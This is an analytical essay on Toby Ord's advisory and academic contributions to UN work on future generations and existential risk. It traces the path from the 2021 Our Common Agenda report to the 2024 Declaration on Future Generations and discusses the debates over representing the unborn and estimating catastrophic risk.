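# Toby Ord's advice to the United Nations on future generations and existential risk

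## What Ord did for the UN

Toby Ord is an Australian philosopher at the University of Oxford who studies existential risks, which threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation or some other permanent loss. He explained the subject to general readers in his book *The Precipice* (2020). His earlier work dealt with global health and poverty. In 2009 he founded Giving What We Can, a society whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities, and he helped to start effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. He spent a decade at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024. He is now a Senior Researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and sits on the board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, according to the initiative's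 staff profile, *Dr Toby Ord*.

Between 2020 and 2023, Ord wrote two essays for the UN Development Programme (UNDP), contributed ideas to a report by Secretary-General António Guterres, and co-wrote a policy brief on a declaration that governments were preparing to negotiate. He did this work as an outside academic. Several people and institutions write that he "advised" the UN, but none mentions a UN post or title.

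### From the anniversary declaration to the Summit of the Future

In September 2020 the UN's member states marked the organisation's 75th anniversary with a declaration, General Assembly resolution 75/1. They made twelve commitments, the last of which was to prepare for future crises, and asked Guterres to report back with recommendations within a year. He responded with the United Nations' *Our Common Agenda* (2021), from here on "the 2021 report", which is dated 5 August and came out on 10 September 2021.

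Guterres made many proposals in the report. Several bear directly on Ord's subject: a Declaration on Future Generations, a UN envoy to speak for future generations, a Futures Lab, a regular report on global risks, and an Emergency Platform that would bring governments and others together in a complex global crisis. He also proposed a Global Digital Compact, and a Summit of the Future at which governments would decide how to respond to the proposals.

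He had hoped to hold the Summit in September 2023. Member states asked him to postpone it for a year so they could think longer about some of the proposals, as Colum Lynch reported in *In short, longtermism has arrived* (2022), an explainer for the development news site Devex. Germany and Namibia led the negotiations on the Summit's agenda. At the end of 2022, the Netherlands and Fiji were leading the separate talks on future generations.

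The Summit met in New York on 22 and 23 September 2024. On the first day, the General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future and two texts annexed to it. The Global Digital Compact covers digital technology, including AI, and the Declaration on Future Generations sets out principles and commitments towards people not yet born.

The Assembly adopted the Pact by consensus. Russia and a few allies had proposed a late amendment stating that the UN must not intervene in matters that fall essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The amendment would not have changed the passages on future generations. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African states, moved that the Assembly take no action on it. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions; Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Sudan and Syria voted with Russia. Russia then distanced itself from the consensus,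 as did Argentina.

None of these documents binds states as a treaty does. A Secretary-General can direct his own staff but can only make suggestions to governments. In the report's fifth chapter, Guterres listed changes for the Secretariat and the wider UN system separately from ideas for member states to consider. He wrote there that any decision about the UN's principal organs is for the member states. He had suggested turning the Trusteeship Council, a principal organ that has been dormant since 1994, into a forum acting on behalf of succeeding generations. Lynch reported that by December 2022 the United States and other key members of the Security Council had effectively killed the idea because they did not want to reopen the UN Charter for negotiation.

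A General Assembly declaration carries more political weight because governments have agreed to its wording, but legally it is still a recommendation. Under the Charter, the Assembly can bind states on little beyond the UN's internal business, such as the budget and each member's share of it. A government that ignores the Declaration on Future Generations therefore breaks no treaty, and the Declaration gives no court the power to hear a complaint.

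Before the text existed, Ord and his co-authors acknowledged in the policy brief *Toward a Declaration on Future Generations* (Hale, Moorhouse and colleagues, 2023; "the 2023 brief") that a declaration would not itself create new substantive legal obligations. They argued that it could still serve as a reference point for people drafting treaties and constitutions or deciding court cases. Their precedent was the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, on which governments later built dozens of treaties and courts. It is a fair precedent for what a non-binding text can lead to, though a flattering one, and the two covenants that turned its principles into treaty law did not come into force until 1976.

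### The record of Ord's part

Ord's earliest and best-documented contribution is a seven-page essay in the 2020 edition of UNDP's Human Development Report, which ranks countries by the freedom and opportunity of their people and not by economic output alone. *Existential risks to humanity* (2020) brought the protection of humanity's long-term potential into a publication about development. In a notice from the Future of Humanity Institute, then his employer, Ord said he had long admired the report, had often used it when he worked on global poverty, and wanted "to start up a conversation connecting existential risk with human development". He said the UN already did a good deal on individual risks such as nuclear and biological ones, but less on existential risk as a whole. The UN had therefore published Ord's work before the 2021 report came out, though this does not establish that anybody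 in Guterres's office had read it.

His contribution to the 2021 report itself rests on thinner evidence. The main witnesses are Moorhouse and Balwit (2021), in *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)*, which they published on 17 September 2021, a week after the report's release, for readers in the effective altruism movement. By their account the report drew on outside experts, and Ord received a request to contribute as one of them. They name two points that he pressed, among others:

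- "Future generations" does not just mean young people.
- International institutions should begin to deal with risks more severe than COVID-19, up to and including existential risks.

They do not say who at the UN approached him, when, or whether he replied in writing or in conversation. Finlay Moorhouse later wrote the 2023 brief with Ord, which suggests he was well placed to know but not a detached observer.

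Their description fits the procedure that Guterres set out in the annex to the United Nations report. He had invited a group of "thought leaders" to send ideas on one or more of the twelve themes in the anniversary declaration, and he received papers, videos and presentations. But he did not name the thought leaders, so the annex does not show whether Ord was one of them.

*Future Thinking and Future Generations* (Steven and Francuz, 2021), a background paper commissioned as a contribution to the 2021 report, thanks Ord and ten other people for sharing their time and expertise. The others include Edith Brown Weiss, a legal scholar whose work on fairness to future generations inspired Malta's proposal for a UN guardian to protect them; Sophie Howe, then the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales; and Pedro Conceição of UNDP. David Steven of the UN Foundation, a charity that supports the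 UN's work, and Bojan Francuz of New York University's Center on International Cooperation wrote the paper. They separately thank the team in Guterres's office that was working on the report, for discussions that strengthened the paper.

This is better evidence than Moorhouse and Balwit's summary in one respect, because it comes from people who were working with the drafters. But it supports a smaller claim, that Ord helped two writers whose paper went to Guterres's team, and he may have had the same standing as the other ten. The published version of the paper dates from November 2021, two months after the report it was meant to inform, so if a passage appears in both, the report may not have taken it from the paper.

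When the 2021 report came out, Ord wrote on Twitter, as Moorhouse and Balwit quote him, that he "never imagined seeing so many proposals for empowering future generations" and for governing existential risk in a single UN report. He sounds more like a contributor who had not seen the draft than someone who had helped write it, although a tactful adviser might have said the same. He also sounds like an observer in a later Oman Observer column, *Will we survive the next 100 years?*. There he cites the topic's inclusion in the 2021 report and its prominence on the agenda of The Elders, a group of former world leaders, as signs of growing global interest in reducing the risk of extinction.

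Others have made stronger claims about Ord's work for the UN than he has. In June 2023 Ord gave an interview to 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity of which he has been a trustee. The host, Rob Wiblin, introduced *The Precipice* as a book "referenced extensively" in the 2021 report. Wiblin cited no passage, and in the same sentence he misdated the book to 2021 instead of 2020. His claim still needs to be checked against the full text of the report. He then listed organisations that Ord had advised, including the World Health Organization, the World Bank and the UK Prime Minister's Office, but did not mention the UN itself. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative does say that Ord has advised the UN, but gives no date or description of the work. The nearest thing to independent confirmation from a journalist is Lynch's passing remark that Ord "has advised the U.N. on its strategy for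 the future", but Lynch does not say how he knew.

After the 2021 report's release, UNDP published a second, shorter essay by Ord in its 2021/2022 Human Development Report. *What kind of institution is needed for existential security?* (2022) is about what an international body would need in order to keep existential risk permanently low. The diplomats preparing the Summit could still use it.

Ord wrote the January 2023 brief with Moorhouse, Oxford public policy professor Thomas Hale, and Anne-Marie Slaughter, the head of the think tank New America. They recommended what the Declaration on Future Generations should contain and which UN bodies should support it. Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government published the brief, so it is one of the many papers that academics address to negotiators, not work done for the UN. The discussion was already under way, and Hale and colleagues cite a paper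 on possible elements of the declaration that Fiji and the Netherlands had drawn up in September 2022.

The brief is the last dated item in this record. By June 2023, Ord was talking about Secretary-General Guterres much as an informed outsider might. Guterres had just commented on warnings that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and Ord told 80,000 Hours that the comment was "probably about as close as we'll hear from him on this topic".

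### Who else advised Guterres

Ord was one participant in a very large consultation. Guterres describes its four tracks in the annex to the United Nations report. They were for member states, thought leaders, young people, and civil society with other partners, and all four built on an anniversary survey that more than 1.5 million people had answered online.

Guterres consulted governments first, writing to every permanent representative in October 2020. He heard from them at an informal meeting of the General Assembly that December and again in July 2021. In between, the UN Foundation held a series of breakfast dialogues for them, where some of the thought leaders also spoke. Besides the thought leaders, Guterres invited several high-level groups of experts, practitioners and former leaders. The Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank, ran an experimental digital consultation that produced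 more than 520 proposals from over 1,750 participants in 147 countries.

The young people's track matters most for a comparison with Ord. The UN Foundation hosted a group of "next generation fellows". Steven and Francuz name eight of them, from countries including Uganda, Lebanon, Nepal and Mexico. The fellows convened action groups, talked with young people who had never dealt with the UN, and published their own report, *Our Future Agenda*. Guterres states in the annex that their work informed his recommendations on young people and future generations, but he doesn't credit any individual thought leader with anything as specific.

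So many people contributed to the 2021 report that its resemblance to Ord's advice is weak evidence that he influenced it. Steven and Francuz also treat future generations as people who are not yet born, so the drafters could have taken that point from them, from Brown Weiss, or from earlier UN documents, such as a 2013 Secretary-General's report that called for a High Commissioner for Future Generations. Ord's other point concerned risks worse than COVID-19. Guterres does warn near the start of the 2021 report that the pandemic may pale beside future challenges, but he was writing in its second year and could have reached that view without Ord.

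Documents could distinguish Ord's influence from everyone else's. The invitation to him and his dated reply would show what he proposed. Comparing these proposals with the other thought leaders' papers would show which ones only he had made. Successive drafts of the report would show whether any of those entered the text after his reply arrived. A citation of *The Precipice* in the final version would be weaker evidence, since drafters often cite a book to support something they had already decided to say.

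Testimony from the drafting team would also help. Lynch reports that Volker Türk, then an adviser to Guterres, led the team. Such testimony would need some care, because Ord's friends and colleagues have a reason to play up his part and UN officials have a reason to play it down. By late 2022, after the arrest of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, one of effective altruism's largest donors, UN officials were trying to keep their distance from the movement, and they pointed out that the phrase "succeeding generations" had been in the Charter since 1945. Their memories conflict even on a harmless question. One UN insider told Lynch that some contributors had taken inspiration from *The Ministry for the Future*, Kim Stanley Robinson's novel about an agency that defends the unborn. Another official replied that the novel had not influenced the report's key authors and that any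 similarity was a coincidence.

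## Who counts as future generations, and who speaks for them

Ord stressed to the UN that "future generations" does not just mean young people. A teenager can march, petition and soon vote, but someone who will be born in 2090 cannot yet influence the governments whose decisions she will live with. Hale and colleagues built the 2023 brief on this distinction. They defined future generations as "all people yet to be born", with no end date. They called the young natural allies of the unborn, but warned that lumping them together risks diminishing the special needs of both.

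Guterres also kept the groups apart, in separate halves of a chapter of the 2021 United Nations report. But he mostly looked no further than 2100. He gave 10.9 billion as the number of births this century, and suggested that an envoy might represent the people born "over the coming century". Hale and colleagues described people alive today as roughly the 10,000th generation of humans, and saw no clear reason to rule out another 10,000. If births continued at this century's rate for another 200,000 years, about 28 trillion people would be born, about 2,500 times Guterres's figure.

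Steven and Francuz also studied this century's births, focusing on where they will occur. In the UN's reference scenario, 85% will be in Africa or Asia and 71% in countries that now have low or lower-middle incomes. Today's high-income countries will account for 8%. In 110 countries, which Steven and Francuz call "Future Majority" countries, the people yet to be born this century outnumber those already alive. They describe a "paradox of future generations": investment in human development today will make future generations smaller while giving each person better prospects. The 10.9 billion therefore depends partly on policy, and a government cannot judge how well it serves future generations by how many people are born.

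A decision about nuclear waste shows why the time horizon matters. Suppose a government can build a cheap store that will hold for 250 years, or a costly one deep underground that will hold for 100,000. An envoy for people born over the coming century would have little reason to press for the costly one, since nearly all of them will have died before the cheap one leaks. The definition in the 2023 brief also includes people living near the site in the years 2400 and 50,000, so the extra money may be well spent. Steven and Francuz's approach would direct attention to the site itself, and to whether a rich country was planning to put its waste in a poor one.

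Governments eventually chose the definition without an end date. Guterres was using it by March 2023, when he wrote of "all people who will come after us" in the United Nations' *To Think and Act for Future Generations* (2023), his first policy brief for the Summit. The United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) defines future generations as "all those generations that do not yet exist, and who will inherit this planet", and covers children and youth in a separate paragraph. The definition comes almost unchanged from the 2022 elements paper by Fiji and the Netherlands.

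### The case for a voice at the UN

The moral argument that Hale and colleagues gave for representing future generations has four steps:

1. A system of government owes much of its legitimacy to including everyone whose life it predictably influences.
2. Today's decisions, especially international ones, predictably influence people who are not yet born.
3. Those people cannot argue for their own interests.
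4. The living must therefore put protections in place on their behalf.

The second and third steps are hard to deny, but the first is more contentious. Political theorists call it the all-affected principle, and taken literally it would give Bangladeshis a say in American energy policy. A milder version, that institutions should consider the interests of everyone they affect, is enough for the argument. Hale and colleagues probably meant this version, since they compared future people with young children and the natural environment, neither of which takes part in government.

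The conclusion doesn't yet require a spokesman, because courts can provide some protection without one. Hale and colleagues cite a survey that found references to future generations in 81 of 196 national constitutions. They also cite a 2021 climate ruling in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that one generation must not use up most of the country's carbon budget and leave the next with drastic cuts. The case for a UN official depends on a further premise, that nobody at the UN will reliably raise future generations' interests unless it is somebody's job. Guterres offered some support for this premise in the March 2023 United Nations brief, where he wrote that nearly 400 General Assembly resolutions referred to future generations, yet the UN had no dedicated mechanism for taking those generations into account.

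It is less certain that an official would make much difference. Guterres saw "ample evidence" that advocates for the future improve decisions. Steven and Francuz were less enthusiastic about the national commissioners and guardians that already existed. These offices had drawn some attention to long-term problems, but some had not survived changes of government, and politicians had generally tolerated them only when they did not have too much power. Steven and Francuz also complained that people who debate future generations tend to design institutions before deciding which policies they want.

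People born in 2150 cannot authorise, instruct or dismiss someone who claims to speak for them today, whereas voters can remove a member of parliament and a client can sack a lawyer. Such a representative could therefore pass off their own opinions as those of future people. Guterres conceded that there is a great deal about future people "that we cannot presume to know".

Hale and colleagues replied that the spokesman would not need to know what future people will value. They chose themes that matter on a wide range of views about those values, and they put future people's freedom to choose their own path ahead of predicting their choices. The office would report on risks, point out where UN decisions neglected future generations, advocate for the declaration's principles and bring together similar national bodies, but it would not make decisions.

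This answer works well when the interests of future people are hardly in doubt, as with an uninhabitable planet, but less well when they have interests on both sides. If a government borrows to build a railway, future people inherit both the railway and the debt, and a spokesman could argue for or against it. Hale and colleagues also wanted a High Commissioner rather than an envoy, because a High Commissioner would have more independence and standing (the UN has only two, for human rights and for refugees). But only governments could dismiss this official, so making him more independent of them would also make him less accountable.

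Steven and Francuz also proposed an envoy or guardian, along with an informal alliance of Future Majority countries. Those governments at least answer to people living where most of this century's births will take place, but they face the same short-term pressures as other governments. And because membership would be based on where people will be born this century, the alliance would have no particular claim to speak for people born later.

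**Present poverty should come first.** In 2022 the G77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, objected to a draft of the elements paper. The group was "extremely disappointed" that most of its written suggestions were missing, and asked whose suggestions Fiji and the Netherlands had used instead. It found nothing in the paper on eradicating poverty, ending hunger or creating decent jobs for the young, and saw no need to rush. In another statement, the G77 said there could be no sustainable future for anyone without action on present poverty, hunger and debt. It asked for technology transfer to developing countries on preferential terms.

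Members of the G77 differed in emphasis. In a later round of talks, the United Arab Emirates aligned itself with a G77 statement and then asked for the declaration to include Guterres's recommendations, beginning with an envoy. Fiji and Jamaica, also G77 members, both helped lead the talks.

Hale and colleagues opened with this objection and replied that prevention is cheaper than cure. Before COVID-19, the United States spent less than $10 billion a year on preventing the next pandemic, and the whole world probably spent not much more than twice that. Projections of the pandemic's lasting economic cost reach $50 trillion or more. They added that most people born this century will live in the Global South, so considering future generations largely means considering the South. They also made long-term development one of their themes.

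Guterres went further and wrote that there is "no trade-off" between present and future needs, arguing that every solution to present problems needs a longer-term perspective. In an endnote to the March 2023 United Nations brief, he described this as a common point in the consultations, "captured in particular" in an August 2022 version of the Oxford brief by "Thomas Hale and others". His office therefore knew of the paper months before the Blavatnik School published it, although he did not name Ord there.

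The pandemic figures are a strong argument for preparedness, but preparedness benefits people alive today, so a government could accept the argument without caring about the unborn. Cases like the nuclear waste store are harder, because people alive today pay for something that benefits only distant generations. That money could have built clinics, so the claim that there is "no trade-off" is wrong. Hale and colleagues were more careful, and asked why anyone should spend "scarce time and effort" on future generations when present needs are so great.

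The idea is connected to longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Ord is one of its best-known defenders. The philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, has argued since 2021 that people who consider trillions of possible future lives can come to see the suffering of people alive today as trivial by comparison. If Torres is right, a UN office for future generations could give that way of thinking official standing.

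Hale and colleagues did not answer the charge of longtermism by name, and the word appears in their brief only in the titles of works they cite. They asked governments only to protect the interests of future generations "alongside our own". They also thought that the world spends far too little on very large risks, even if only the living count. A reader can agree with both points and still believe that a hungry child today has a stronger claim than people not yet born. But they also wrote that future lives could outnumber ours many times over, and anyone who gives each of those lives equal weight will fairly quickly arrive at something like longtermism.

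Governments did not take that approach in the Declaration. They gave no estimate of how many people will live in the future and did not say how much weight those people should have against the living. Guterres did use the word "long-termism" in the 2021 United Nations report, but he listed it with "forward action and adaptability" as something his proposed Futures Lab would encourage. He seems to have meant a habit of planning ahead. Torres's criticism therefore applies better to the philosophy of some of the brief's authors than to anything the UN has adopted.

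### What survived the negotiations

Hale and colleagues wanted a short declaration. They pointed out that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights has fewer than 1,800 words in English, and warned drafters against stringing together "parochial interests and pet issues". A subject belonged in the text if today's choices about it were within our collective control and would have large effects lasting far into the future. Their four themes were a sustainable planet, emerging technology, existential risk and long-term development. States would reaffirm the declaration about every 25 years. They could update the themes but would keep the two basic principles: that future people matter morally and that the living have a duty to protect them.

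| | Hale and colleagues, 2023 | United Nations report, 2021 | United Nations Declaration, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Four themes | Duties to succeeding generations | 10 principles, 13 commitments, 9 actions |
| Voice | High Commissioner preferred to an envoy | Special Envoy | Governments "take note" of the Envoy proposal |
| Forum | Trusteeship Council, a new body or a wider role for an existing one | Repurposed Trusteeship Council | No standing forum |
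| Foresight | Regular reports from the voice's office | Futures Lab | General support for foresight, with no mention of the Lab |
| Review | About every 25 years, indefinitely | A mechanism to monitor long-term governance | One meeting in the 2028–29 session |

In his March 2023 brief, Guterres dropped the idea of using the Trusteeship Council and recommended a commission under the General Assembly instead. The Blavatnik School of Government published another brief in 2024 on how an envoy and a UN forum could work together. Governments created neither the commission nor the forum.

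By then the Netherlands and Jamaica were leading the talks. On 26 March they issued the United Nations' *Zero Draft of the Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), which had seven principles and ten commitments. Peace Child International's *Commentary on the Zero Draft* dismissed it as "just another bland UN document" full of old promises. The adopted text is longer and does not mention existential risk by name. It covers sport in schools and the return of museum pieces to their countries of origin, as Hale and colleagues had feared.

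The document is long partly because it responds to the G77's concerns. Governments promised to eradicate poverty, recognised the special challenges of African countries and small island states, and affirmed the right to development. They also promised to promote technology transfer, but on "mutually agreed" rather than preferential terms. Any one of these commitments may be a delegation's main reason for signing, even if it looks like a pet issue to someone in Oxford.

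The drafters weakened the language of rights early on. The zero draft would have had governments guarantee the "rights of future generations" to thrive. The United Nations' *REV1 Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) changed "rights" to "ability". The United Nations' *REV2 Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) used "opportunity" instead, and replaced "our obligations to future generations" with "our pledge". The adopted text contains no right specific to future generations. Legal experts still wanted stronger rights-based language after the Summit, according to Eco-Business' *The United Nations wants to appoint a special envoy for future generations*.

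The proposal for an Envoy came closer to being adopted. In the zero draft, governments would "encourage" Guterres to appoint one, and in the second revision they would "request" it, though both clauses were among several options. In the United Nations' *REV3 Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), they only "take note" of his proposal, a phrase that in UN usage signals neither approval nor disapproval.

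The review shrank over the same drafts. At first, the Netherlands and Jamaica suggested a regular forum or meeting that would "reaffirm and update" the duties of the living every five years, "creating a living compact between past, present, and future". In the 2023 brief, Hale and colleagues had called for a very similar "dynamic compact" that each generation would reaffirm. The second revision dropped the compact and limited the five-yearly meeting to checking implementation. The third revision kept only one meeting.

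Even that version took months of argument over every sentence, according to PassBlue's *Who Could Be the Special Envoy for Future Generations?* (2024). The Netherlands and Jamaica put the third revision under a silence procedure, in which a text stands unless somebody objects by a deadline, and "some delegations and one group" objected. The blog post *Declaration on Future Generations: Revised Text* (2024) reports that when the two countries sent a new version to the Assembly's president on 9 September, one delegation still had concerns about paragraphs 15 and 22. In the third revision, those paragraphs covered the role of families and the peaceful resolution of conflict, including the aim of "a safer world without nuclear weapons". The adopted Declaration adds a phrase about family-friendly policies and omits the one about nuclear weapons.

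### What exists in late 2026

There is still no record of an Envoy taking office. Tilbury (2026) writes in *Future Generations in Global Governance* that the appointment had seemed close. Weeks after the Summit, Guy Ryder, the UN's under-secretary-general for policy, told a conference in Hamburg that Guterres intended to make the appointment "in the coming weeks". His office had terms of reference and a budget ready by July 2025, but the member states' budget committee had declined to fund the post that June, and it was missing from the proposed budget for 2026.

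The UN describes the appointment as "temporarily on hold" on its page about the commitment, *Paragraph 32(a)*. It attributes the delay to its financial situation and ongoing reforms, including UN80, the efficiency drive that Guterres launched in 2025. Tilbury, a former Commissioner for Future Generations in Gibraltar, found the post still on hold in August 2026.

Some supporters want to bypass the budget committee. The School of International Futures' *A UN Champion for Future Generations Cannot Wait* argues for an immediate appointment with philanthropic support. This would solve the funding problem but make the lack of authorisation worse, because private donors would be paying for a representative whom future generations cannot choose. Some of the donors most interested in the far future also belong to the effective altruism movement, which UN officials were distancing themselves from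 in 2022.

The Futures Lab does exist, as a network that builds foresight skills across the UN. Tilbury also reports that Jamaica and the Netherlands have formed a Group of Friends of Future Generations to press other governments to carry out the Declaration. Guterres's office was to set up a network of officials responsible for future generations in each part of the UN, with a first meeting planned for early 2026. Tilbury doesn't say whether they met. These arrangements are useful and inexpensive, but none of them can speak for future generations with the authority that Hale and colleagues had in mind.

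Tilbury contrasts the UN's progress with the European Commission's. In March 2026 the Commission adopted a Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness as the EU's contribution to the Pact for the Future, with a named commissioner and a progress report due in early 2028. The Commission moved faster than the UN, but the commissioner's portfolio also covers youth, culture and sport, and much of the strategy concerns jobs, housing and a "Youth Check" on new policies. These measures would benefit people alive today most, and the Commission has come close to treating the young and the unborn as one group, which the 2023 brief warned against.

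Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reports that the Security Council had held ten straw polls by the end of November without agreeing on a successor, and describes the UN as hard hit by American funding cuts. The next Secretary-General may appoint an Envoy, but governments only took note of the idea and did not request it. The review is more secure because governments decided on it themselves. The General Assembly is due to hold it during the session that opens in September 2028, and the Secretary-General at the time must report on what states and the UN have done.

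## Existential risk as a matter for the UN

Governments named existential risk in the Pact for the Future, though not in the Declaration on Future Generations, and they did not define it. In the 2023 brief, Hale and colleagues define an existential risk as a worldwide danger that could "permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential to continue a desirable existence".

A global catastrophic risk also threatens very great harm worldwide, but people might recover from it. COVID-19 is a clear example. Hale and colleagues cite estimates that it caused around 20 million excess deaths, or about one for every 400 people alive. It never came close to ending civilisation. A far deadlier virus, engineered to spread before it caused symptoms, might do so.

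Nuclear war is harder to classify. Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests for years, and nobody knows whether enough people would survive to rebuild. In *Risky Business*, Lacey reported from a seminar at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, that Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war this century at 1 in 1,000. Ord thinks a nuclear war that humanity would recover from is much more likely.

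Hale and colleagues allow that runaway warming might itself be an existential catastrophe. They also describe climate change as a "risk factor", which makes other catastrophes more likely. For example, drought and migration could make war between nuclear powers more likely. If this raised the chance of an existential catastrophe this century from 15% in a stable climate to 16% in a hot one, warming would add one percentage point of existential risk, even if heat alone could never end civilisation.

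In the 2021 United Nations report, Guterres described the ability to spread disinformation on a large scale and undermine scientific facts as "an existential risk to humanity". This is one of three uses of "existential risk" that Hale and colleagues count in the report. Moorhouse and Balwit, who otherwise welcomed the report, called this use "dispiritingly inappropriate". They were right, since societies have recovered from long periods of official lying. Guterres could have defended the weaker claim that disinformation is a risk factor, because people who distrust their health ministry will be slower to contain an epidemic. But almost any serious problem, including corruption, debt and bad schools, can weaken a society's response. If all of them count as existential risks, the term no longer helps a government decide what to deal with first.

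The word "desirable" in the definition is also disputable. It goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2013 definition, which appears in *Extinction of the human species*, included the permanent and drastic destruction of intelligent life's potential for "desirable future development". A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify, even if everyone survived it. Some scholars of catastrophic risk object that this ties the field to one group's idea of a good future. The objection is particularly strong at the UN, where 193 governments disagree about what a good society looks like. They could avoid most of the dispute by limiting "existential risk" to extinction and unrecoverable collapse, which none of them wants.

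### Why governments do too little

The economic argument for involving the UN is that protection against existential risk is a global public good, which benefits every country no matter who pays for it. Suppose a worldwide system for detecting engineered viruses costs $5 billion and is worth $100 billion to people alive today. A country with 1% of the world's population gains about $1 billion, so it loses $4 billion if it pays for the system alone, and it gets the same protection free if somebody else pays. If every country reasons like this, nobody builds the system.

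A common forum could help because it lets governments make their promises conditional on one another. If 100 such countries each agree to pay $50 million, each gains twenty times what it spends. Hale and colleagues say that the UN could provide this forum "at the highest level", citing Ord's 2020 essay for UNDP. Ord's colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute (2017) had argued that nations would underinvest in reducing existential risks because the benefit is a global public good.

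The detection system might be worth another $900 billion to people born over the next few centuries, but they can't vote or pay taxes now. Even a single world government would therefore spend too little if it answered only to the living. A forum of states addresses countries' failure to cooperate but not their neglect of future people, which is why Hale and colleagues also wanted a voice for future generations. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, discussed both problems in a lecture that the Australian Treasury (2026) published in May.

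The case for the UN is strongest for risks where safety depends on the least careful country. A rich country could not prevent an engineered pandemic by itself, for example, because one careless laboratory abroad could undo its efforts. It could, however, track dangerous asteroids and deflect one by itself, and it would have good reason to do so even if no other country contributed.

Actual spending on reducing existential risk is low. According to Hale and colleagues, the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans germ warfare, has a yearly budget comparable to that of a fast-food restaurant. They add that the world appears to spend more on ice cream than on reducing the risks from emerging technologies. These comparisons don't show how much safety more money would buy.

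Short terms of office make the neglect worse. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the total chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 6, with the largest share coming from AI. A constant risk of 0.18% a year gives nearly the same total. The chance of getting through a hundred years is then 0.9982 to the power of 100, or about 83.5%, which leaves a 16.5% chance of catastrophe. At the same annual rate, the risk over a five-year term of office is 0.9%.

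A politician who did nothing would thus have a better than 99% chance of leaving office before the catastrophe. A child born this year who would otherwise live to 80 would face a risk of about 13%. Hale and colleagues make the same point about COVID-19, arguing that the chance of a natural pandemic in any one political cycle looked low enough to ignore. Lacey reported that Ord told the seminar no one imagines such an event happening "on their watch".

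The constant rate is only illustrative, and Ord does not think the risk is constant. If much of the risk falls in the decade when some dangerous technology matures, the leaders of that decade will face far more than 0.9%. They may still ignore it, because no such catastrophe will have happened under their predecessors.

### Doubts about the estimate

Ord calls his figure "very rough", according to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), and he has not changed it since. The Oman Observer column mistakenly describes it as the chance that "our species will not survive" the next hundred years. Ord's estimate also covers catastrophes that leave people alive but without a future worth having.

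Nobody can calculate the figure from past cases, since there have been none. The best historical evidence concerns natural risks, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, which humans have survived for about 3,000 centuries. If the natural risk had been 1 in 6 per century, the chance of surviving that long would have been less than 1 in 10^100, so the true natural risk must be far lower. But humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for only 81 years and has even less experience of engineered viruses, so Ord has to rely on judgement for these risks.

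Ord replied to this kind of doubt in his 2022 essay for UNDP by pointing to progress in forecasting. People have become better at giving probabilities to uncertain events and checking how often they are right. This is encouraging, but forecasters learn from questions that resolve within a few years, so a good record on elections and oil prices doesn't show that they can tell a 1% risk of extinction from a 10% one.

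A better reply is that the case for action does not depend on the exact number. Suppose Ord's estimate is ten times too high, and the true risk is 1 in 60 over the century. If every such catastrophe killed everyone, that risk would still mean an average of about 1.4 million deaths a year, more than road accidents cause. The figure is an upper limit because some existential catastrophes would leave survivors, but it excludes people not yet born. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* makes the related point that governments have a reason to act, whatever they think about the far future, because these disasters could kill billions of people.

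The uncertainty matters more when governments decide how much to spend. Ord has suggested 1% of global GDP, according to the Oman Observer, which would be more than $1 trillion a year. Justifying that amount would require evidence of how much particular measures reduce the risk. The estimate of 1 in 6 for the total risk is a reason to look for good projects, but it does not provide that evidence.

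### Doubts about the UN

The five permanent members of the Security Council all have nuclear weapons, and each can veto a binding decision, so the states responsible for much of the oldest man-made existential risk can stop the Council from acting on it. The UN has worked on this risk since January 1946, when the first General Assembly resolution set up a commission on atomic energy, but thousands of warheads remain. Moorhouse and Balwit warned in 2021 of a very large gap between words and practice in international politics.

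They also saw grounds for hope, because every country cares about its own continued existence. The 2023 brief includes two precedents for success. The World Health Organization led the eradication of smallpox, and every state ratified the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But no major power had much reason to keep smallpox or those chemicals. Nuclear powers, by contrast, believe that their weapons protect them, and a government that slows down a dangerous technology may fear that a rival will not.

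Ord's 2022 essay is about an institution that does not exist. Its purpose would be to achieve "existential security", a state in which humanity has reduced the present risk and has arrangements to keep it low. Ord did not claim that the UN could already do this. He compared the task to putting out the fires already burning and then creating fire brigades and fire-safety codes. Existential security requires both steps because even a modest risk adds up if it never ends. At a risk of 1 in 6 per century, humanity would have a 58% chance of lasting three more centuries and less than a 1% chance of lasting thirty.

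Such an institution would need expert forecasters who could see new dangers early. It would also need the trust of the public and elites in many countries. Ord thought it might learn how to earn that trust from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarizes climate science with input from all nations. It would have to coordinate states that bear unequal burdens and keep their support for generations, as some national constitutions have done. He conceded that governments do not yet support the idea enough to give up the necessary sovereignty.

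Ord expected that a new crisis might change governments' minds, as the Second World War had led to the UN. This hope is hard to reconcile with his own observation that existential risk allows "no second chances". The crisis would have to frighten governments into giving up power but still leave them in place. COVID-19 was roughly that kind of crisis, and it has not led to an institution like the one he described.

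The Alternative Global, a network that covers grassroots movements, reprinted most of the essay in *To face down existential risks like climate change and nuclear war*. Its editors doubted that political elites, or even bodies like the IPCC, could create the necessary legitimacy, and thought that trust had to grow upwards from communities. They have a point about trust, as the resistance to vaccines during the pandemic showed. But a community cannot inspect another country's missile silos or laboratories, so local trust could support an international institution but not replace it.

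### From the 2021 report to the Pact

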